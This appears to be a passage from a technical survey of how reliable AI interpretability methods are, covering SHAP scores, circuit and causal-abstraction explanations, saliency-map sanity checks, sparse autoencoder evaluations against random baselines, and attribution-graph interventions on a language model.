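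Running the model again is more reliable than either. At an income of 5.5, the three income models output 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so one extra run distinguishes them. The number of runs needed rises quickly when many inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten inputs that may each change by 5%, in a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This is a lot of computation for one explanation, but the scores offer no such guarantee.

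### When a score excludes something

Users can learn more from a model's scores if they know that the model is simple. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how simple a model has to be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the explained prediction alone would have allowed.

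If the bank discloses only that its model is a decision tree with numerical inputs, and the tree can have any depth, interventional SHAP scores rule out nothing. For any finite group of other applicants and any outputs that a tree could give them, with probability 1 some tree gives them exactly those outputs while keeping the original applicant's prediction and scores the same. This is because SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one value with the applicant, and a deep tree can place every other applicant in a tiny box that avoids all such points. If the tree has at most K levels of tests, it has at most 2ᴷ boxes, and the scores become informative.

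Gradients are also uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because the slope at one point may hold only very close to that point. They become informative if the user also knows a limit on how steep the model can be and how fast its slope can change. For this reason, Günther and colleagues suggest that explanations should include information about the model's stability. Their definition of "informative" is weak, however, because a score that rules out a single unlikely pattern meets it even if the score doesn't help the applicant.

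A rule without exceptions, such as "the model approves everyone with an income above 6 and debts below 2", is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the decision throughout a region. If the rule holds for only 99% of the region, it doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions on a finite group of applicants, because all of them could be exceptions.

### A score of zero for the input that fixes the output

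Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compare SHAP scores with guarantees of this kind. One of their examples is a model with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x2. Yet at the input (1, 1), SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1/4.

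The average output is 3/4. Knowing only x1 makes the expected output 1, and knowing only x2 makes it 5/4. x1 therefore raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its score is 0. x2 raises the expected output by 1/2 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its score is 1/4. The inputs are independent, so the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP agree, and the choice between them doesn't cause this result.

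The example comes from a family that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva introduced in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024). By making the two outputs for x1 = 0 more extreme, they can raise the score of x2 without limit while the score of x1 stays at 0. They also construct smooth models with the same problem. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) trace the problem to the use of expected outputs. These depend on the model's behaviour across many inputs, so its behaviour in regions irrelevant to the prediction can change the scores.

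In SHAP's defence, its scores divide up the difference between this output, 1, and the average, 3/4, which is different from showing which features fix the output. The score of 0 for x1 is an average over four baselines. x1 scores 1/2 against (0, 0), −1/2 against (0, 1) and 0 against the other two, so the opposite effects cancel out. SHAP interaction values would make the cancellation visible, because they assign 1/4 to x1 by itself, 1/2 to x2 by itself and −1/2 to the pair.

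The defence does not justify reading a zero as "this input doesn't matter". If the bank names x2 as the main reason for its decision, an applicant who changes x2 will still get the same decision. Létoffé and colleagues call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their examples support this for papers that treat low scores as proof of irrelevance. The examples do not show how often trained models behave this way, and they do not undermine conclusions about differences from an average.

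### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues propose replacement scores built on two definitions from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output, where removing any input from the set would lose that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that could be changed to get a different output, where changing only some of them would not be enough. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. In the example, {x1} is the only explanation of either kind, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

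The corrected scores keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function, which was the expected output given a set of known inputs. The new function is 1 if those inputs guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the example, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0. An input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

Unlike SHAP scores, the corrected scores don't show whether an input pushed the output up or down, or by how much. If the output is a number, the user also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. Neither kind of score distinguishes the two-entry loan model from its additive counterpart, 3/4·x1 + 3/4·x2 − 1/2. In each model, both entries are needed to guarantee an output of 1, so every corrected score is 1/2.

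A guarantee is also hard to check for a complex model, because it must hold for every possible value of the remaining inputs. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. It treats a set of inputs as sufficient if every example in the sample that shares those values also has the same output. When there are many inputs and few examples, a set can pass just because the sample contains no counterexample.

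Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using the same samples for both. Average agreement on the top five inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe the rankings as having essentially no correlation, which fits the result for the digits but not for the irises. The two definitions often lead to different rankings, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking would serve a user better.

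### Many explanations for one small network

Explanations based on a network's internals have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria for such explanations allow only one. They trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for an exhaustive search.

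The researchers first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that give every correct answer on their own. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. A circuit can have many interpretations because the gate a unit represents depends on the cutoff between activations that count as "0" and those that count as "1". For example, if a unit adds two inputs and its activation is 0, 1 or 2, it is an OR gate when the cutoff is between 0 and 1 and an AND gate when the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

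Next they started from an algorithm and searched the network for its intermediate steps. More than one algorithm computes XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". To test whether an algorithm matches the network, a researcher runs the algorithm on one input but replaces an intermediate value with its value from another input, then makes the corresponding replacement in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

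Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. The two searches together produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

The median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one explanation. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four gates.

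Some of these circuits may reflect real redundancy, since a network can compute the same answer in two places. But redundancy does not explain why two different algorithms fit the same units. The circuit criterion is also weak, because a circuit can work on its own even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

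### How an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction matches an algorithm to a network through interventions. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if some mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables makes interventions on the two agree. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that exact agreement does not by itself locate each variable in the network. A "constructive" abstraction does so by giving each variable its own separate block of units, which may leave some units unassigned.

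Concepts are often spread across many neurons, so researchers usually translate the activations into new coordinates before looking for blocks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

Network B from the loan example shows how this works. At its hidden layer, B's state consists of the two entries and the hidden unit h, which is active only for applicants who meet neither condition. Now consider an algorithm that B doesn't appear to use. It first checks whether the two entries are equal, and then approves the applicant if they are equal and the income is steady. Translate B's four states as follows:

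| Applicant (income, record) | Are the entries equal? | Steady income? | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the approved applicant, (1, 1), changing the answer "equal" to "not equal" gives the answers 0 and 1, which belong to applicant (1, 0). Translating these answers back puts B into that applicant's state, so B outputs 0, as the algorithm does. Every other swap also produces a real applicant's state and the right output. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, but the comparison of the entries happened in the translation table.

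The general proof relies on similar freedom. It assumes that different inputs produce different states at every layer, that some state at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. These conditions hold at least approximately for many language models.

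Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations can also be learned in practice. In their task, a model reads that two friends, such as Juana and Kristi, found a mango and that Kristi then gave it to someone. The model has to name the recipient, Juana. Their candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear translation, untrained language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, even though they cannot do the task.

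### Restrictions that make the match meaningful

A linear translation would not have worked for network B. Inserting the "equal" answer from applicant (0, 0) into (1, 0) has to raise the output from 0 to 1, while the reverse swap has to leave the output at 0. B's output is a linear function of its state, so under a linear translation the two swaps would change the output by equal and opposite amounts, not by 1 and 0.

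Linear translations were also less prone to false matches in the experiments on language models. While the largest model was being trained, the accuracy of its linear match rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout. Even linear matches sometimes scored higher than the model itself, however, so restricting translations to linear ones doesn't rule out every false match.

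Restricting the translation is justified only if the network represents its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, but it describes non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, though a researcher who relies on it could miss a variable that the model represents non-linearly.

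A translation can also be tested on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear translation had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. If it had found a real step in the model's computation, it should have worked for those names too. Another useful control is to fit the same translation to a copy of the network with random weights, because a perfect match there shows that the translation can supply the algorithm by itself.

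Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if the user only wants to predict what an edit will do and each explanation predicts it correctly. Ablating h in network A has the same effect under every mapping, so the choice of mapping matters only when a researcher claims that h carries out a particular step of an algorithm.

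## Tests on models whose workings are known or random

Researchers can expose weaknesses in many explanation methods, not only translations between networks and algorithms, by fitting an explanation to a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has none of what the original model learned, so if a method gives much the same explanation for both, the explanation wasn't about what the model learned. Researchers can also build a model or data set whose workings they chose themselves, then check whether the method's explanation matches those workings.

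A network with random weights still computes a function, and SHAP can correctly score how much each input contributes to its output. A similar explanation before and after randomisation therefore counts against a method only if the user wants to know what the model learned in training, as people debugging a model usually do.

### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran such tests on saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a classification. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the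 true labels.

| Method | What it computes | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the output to each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity of the output to the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Sensitivity multiplied by the pixel's value, or by its distance from a baseline | The object stays visible, but the signs of the scores are scrambled |
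| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Versions of the first two that discard negative gradients at each ReLU | The map hardly changes |

Gradient times input keeps the object visible because a black pixel has a value of zero, so it scores zero whatever the weights are. The outline of a white digit on a black background therefore survives any randomisation. The signs of the scores do not, and the correlation between the original and randomised scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. An analyst who plots only absolute values could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

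*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what the tests prove, because their outcome depends on the images. An ordinary photograph of a single object may contain little else for a map to highlight, whether the network is trained or random. The paper uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map highlights the object that the network was trained to name. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

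The two results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can reveal which of two objects a network uses. But a bird-shaped map of a bird photograph is poor evidence that the network uses the bird, because scrambling the network's weights leaves the map almost unchanged. All the methods in the table use gradients, so the results don't directly apply to LIME or KernelSHAP.

### Pixels that cannot affect the output

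Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested SHAP on them. The neurons either fire or stay silent at each time step, and many connections have a weight of exactly zero. A pixel whose connections to the hidden layer all have zero weight cannot affect the output, so SHAP's explanations can be partly checked against the weights.

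Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if its score, positive or negative, went beyond a fixed threshold. On average, 47% of the relevant pixels had no connection to the hidden layer. That figure averages three quite different results:

| Samples used by SHAP | Computation time | Pixels wrongly considered relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
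| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

The share fell by more than a third with a hundred times as many samples, so sampling error explains at least that much of it, and probably nearly all of the rest. KernelSHAP uses the interventional version of SHAP, which gives an ignored input an exact score of zero, so any other score for a disconnected pixel is an estimation error. Only the conditional version could give such a pixel a nonzero exact score.

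The slow decline is consistent with this. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample a hundred times larger makes the errors about ten times smaller. But any error above the threshold still counts in full, and if the threshold is low, many small errors will exceed it.

Kar and colleagues attribute the errors to SHAP's inability to look inside the network. Sampling seems a better explanation, because an analyst can score these pixels correctly without knowing the network's connections. Changing only a disconnected pixel never changes the output. The problem is still serious, because users rarely draw a million samples and may read meaning into small scores. The 37% should also be compared with the error rate of picking pixels at random, which equals the proportion of disconnected pixels in the image.

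The researchers' alternative, the abductive explanation, can never include a disconnected pixel, because the other pixels guarantee the output without it. But these explanations are long, averaging 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels for networks with weights of 0 or 1. The faster of two solvers took three to eight minutes to find one. When weights could also be −1, the explanations averaged 280 to 437 pixels, too many for anyone to take in as a reason.

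Because LIME and SHAP rely on the model's outputs for unnatural, perturbed inputs, whoever controls the model can also manipulate the scores.

### Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features a language model has learned, so researchers who want to check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the right features have to create data from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the data was built.

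The SAEs came in four types: top-k, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which selects the strongest activations across a batch of examples instead of within each one) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). In the more realistic setting, where some features were active far more often than others, all four types reached an explained variance of about 71% (100% means perfect reconstruction, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average). The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent.

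In an easier setting, where every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as found if some dictionary entry has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This SAE still explained about 67% of the variance. The top-k result shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features, so the other designs failed at a solvable task. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

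The 7–9% figure is not an estimate for language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because real features are also correlated. But random directions overlap more in their artificial space than in a language model's. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in size in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main language model they studied. The four designs ranked in a similar order on SynthSAEBench, another artificial test, which does include correlated features. The average similarity between a true feature and its best match on that test was 0.64 to 0.83 for top-k and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

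### Partly random sparse autoencoders

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that they had partly fixed at random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** every learned feature keeps a random direction, and only the rule for activating it is trained.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that activates each learned feature stays random, and training sets only its threshold and direction.
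- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The best of these versions scored close to the trained SAE, though they should do much worse if the usual tests detect real features. In the interpretability test, which measures how well a written description of a learned feature predicts the texts that activate it, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. In probing, which tries to detect a concept such as positive sentiment from a single learned feature, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. In causal editing, which might try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating Parisians as French speakers, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

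These comparisons take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on everything. For BatchTopK SAEs on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

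Training does help, though often only a little. On two language models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than several versions of each baseline in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The probing result is damaging because a dictionary of 73,728 directions gives the researcher many chances to find one that happens to detect sentiment, even though a single random direction would do so poorly. The editing result is less damaging than it looks, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore close to the score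 for doing nothing.

The soft-frozen decoder, which did match the trained SAE on editing, is not very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, far above the 0.02 expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of falling within the permitted range, but partial alignment may be enough for an edit. Consistent with this, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered their editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and fixing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.56.

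Korznikov and colleagues, who had earlier designed their own SAE, describe the work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the results on each test separately.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of those models. In one version, they redrew every weight at random while keeping the mean and variance of each weight table. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

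The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. The wider gap for small models fits an earlier finding that such scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts appear rarely, and a random network may preserve that sparse structure.

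Their control condition helps to explain the high scores. When they kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a word appeared, scores fell to about chance. In a random transformer, by contrast, each word always enters as the same vector. An SAE can therefore find a feature that activates on one particular word without the model having to learn anything, and a description of that feature will predict its activations well.

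Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each learned feature. In trained models, the activations spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In random models, they stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The interpretability score does not reflect this difference because a correct description of a trivial feature scores as high as a correct description of an abstract one.

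SAE researchers seem to have accepted much of this criticism. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports second-hand that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the results valid but thought the automated scoring partly explained them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that scores based on written explanations mix up the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics and that the others were noisier than the field had assumed. These replies mainly concern how SAEs are evaluated, so they leave open whether SAEs find the right features.

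### Whether training finds the same features again

When the correct answer isn't known, researchers can still check whether two SAEs agree. SAEs that start from different random weights often don't. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how agreement depends on the amount of training data by training SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

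They paired the learned features of the two SAEs one to one, once by what activates them and once by their directions. A weak match means that both pairings choose the same partner. A strict match also requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 on both counts. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Weak matches | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
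| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data than strict matching needed, and several other test scores did not improve steadily with more data. From those scores alone, someone could conclude that 25 million tokens were enough, although more than four-fifths of the learned features had no strict match in the reference.

A weak match is little evidence on its own that two features represent the same thing. In one moderately similar pair, an automated description linked one feature to cancer and other diseases, while another linked its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs began from the same random weights. If so, some of the agreement comes from those shared starting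 weights rather than from the data.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures how similar random dictionaries are to each other, which gives a baseline for this kind of comparison. In some experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving even though the similarity between SAEs trained from different starting points was within 1.5% of that baseline.

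Dictionaries that disagree may still capture some of the same structure. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features carried little of the information needed for reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that did recur. An SAE may therefore find the same plane each time but represent it with different axes, in which case a researcher who names one of those axes as a concept is naming an arbitrary direction. Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that a feature matters to the model, because two SAEs could find the same single-word features in a random transformer.

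### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

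The paper's first example is BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether a sentence was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, but the researchers acknowledge that these would probably disappear after a correction for multiple tests, since about one in twenty tests passes by chance. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing. This happened because random layers scramble the information about which words a sentence contains without destroying it, so a probe can still learn that some words are positive.

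The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of random copies).

Twenty copies are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048. The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each:

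- **Sentiment:** every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Geography:** a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The word vectors that enter the model already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

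A probe can fail this test even when the information it detects is present in the model. For example, the word vectors already contain much of the information about parts of speech, and the random copies pass it on. The test measures only what training added to the parts of the model that the researcher randomises. In the geography test, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison isolated the contribution of the later layers.

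*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that comparison with random networks is a weak test, because an explanation can pass it even when other, incompatible explanations fit equally well. It attributes this to two causes. The first is underspecification, where the observations are too few or too weak to distinguish between explanations. This mainly affects attributions, probes and SAEs, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by using simpler probes. The second is overdetermination, where the network actually contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects ablation and other causal methods, and the remedy is to try more kinds of intervention.

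The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny model. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Looking instead for the smallest part of the model that works alone would give two answers, A and B, with no reason to prefer either.

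When the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 raises the output to 1, so a correct explanation has to include both units. This test was easy to find because the researchers had designed the model. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the redundant pathways.

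## Interventions in trained networks

A large network can have several pathways to the same answer, even for a simple question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found evidence that the model took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would. They also found evidence that it had memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

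### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million learned features and grouped the important ones by hand. In the graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and a group for the word "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both make "Austin" more likely. Other connections run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

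The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself by suppressing each group, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected Texas. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

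The researchers then replaced the intermediate step. A prompt about Oakland produced a similar graph, with California in place of Texas. Leaving the Dallas prompt unchanged, they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activation.

The swap result alone could also be explained by a California group that promotes "Sacramento" regardless of the question. The suppression experiments are evidence against this, because suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from naming capitals even though the Texas group was not suppressed.

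### Why scores on words cannot name the middle step

SHAP or a context-attribution method would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". Neither could score Texas, because the word is not in the prompt. Running more prompts would not show whether the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento" whether the model goes through California or has memorised the capital for each city. If both mechanisms give the same output for every prompt, they also get the same word scores, just as networks A and B do. The swap can distinguish them because it changes the model's intermediate state without changing the prompt.

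Interventions can also show when a model chooses a word. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude write a couplet whose lines end with "grab it" and "rabbit". Learned features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a second line that ended in "habit". In a related test, they suppressed both words and injected "green" at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, so the disturbance alone was not enough to change the word. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

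### Where the graphs give no explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers call these examples existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operates in a particular case but not how common it is.

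The companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues describes several failures. Asked which of three years World War II ended in, Claude chose "(B) 1945". The graph linked this answer to a learned feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

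A learned feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude has learned features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. The graphs show only active learned features, so the researchers had to find the suppressed ones by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin".

A successful intervention may confirm only part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model adding 36 and 59 used one pathway for the last digit of the answer and another for its approximate size. Suppressing the learned features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the two pathways are separate, but not a simple rule for how each one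 works.

Some agreement between a graph and an experiment is also automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

### Testing SHAP on learned features

Intervening on thousands of learned features is slow, so a quick score that predicted the results would be useful. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP, Integrated Gradients or a simple gradient score could do this for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on single-sentence film reviews. They used an SAE with 32,768 learned features to describe the model's seventh-layer activations at the last token of each review.

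The researchers trained two probes to predict from these learned features whether a review was positive. A linear probe was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network restricted to 116 common features was right 74% of the time. The researchers then used the three methods to score how much each learned feature contributed to a probe's prediction.

To measure causal effects, they steered each of the 116 learned features in turn and recorded how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They compared the sizes of the scores with the sizes of these changes (importance), and the signs and sizes together (direction), using rank correlations. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

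| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient score share a row for the linear probe because their formulas are identical when the function is linear. On the neural network, they agreed moderately to strongly, with correlations of 0.42 between SHAP and the gradient score, 0.62 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and the gradient score. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they identify the causally important learned features.

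The importance results are weak but probably not zero. When the researchers instead drew random sets of 20 learned features, no correlation remained significant after correction across ten draws, but samples that small could easily miss a real effect.

The direction results have a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP. For the linear probe, the average score of a learned feature is

w × (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the background reviews),

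where w is the probe's weight. Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between their averages is mostly chance, and so is the sign of the score. The weight itself does not suffer from this cancellation, which may be why it predicted direction much better. Analysts usually rank inputs by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the signs, which also avoids the problem.

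Scores for individual reviews do not cancel in this way. Across 100 reviews, the scores of active learned features had an average correlation with the direction of ablation effects of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations were weak, but better than those of the averaged scores, which were negative. On importance, scores for individual reviews had no advantage once the researchers excluded inactive learned features, whose ablation cannot change anything.

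### The probe is not the language model

The scores explain the probes, but the interventions measure GPT-2's own output, so a poor match could mean either that the scores misrepresent the probe or that the probe relies on learned features other than those GPT-2 uses to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". For the linear probe, the SHAP values are exact, so a poor match cannot come from errors in calculating them.

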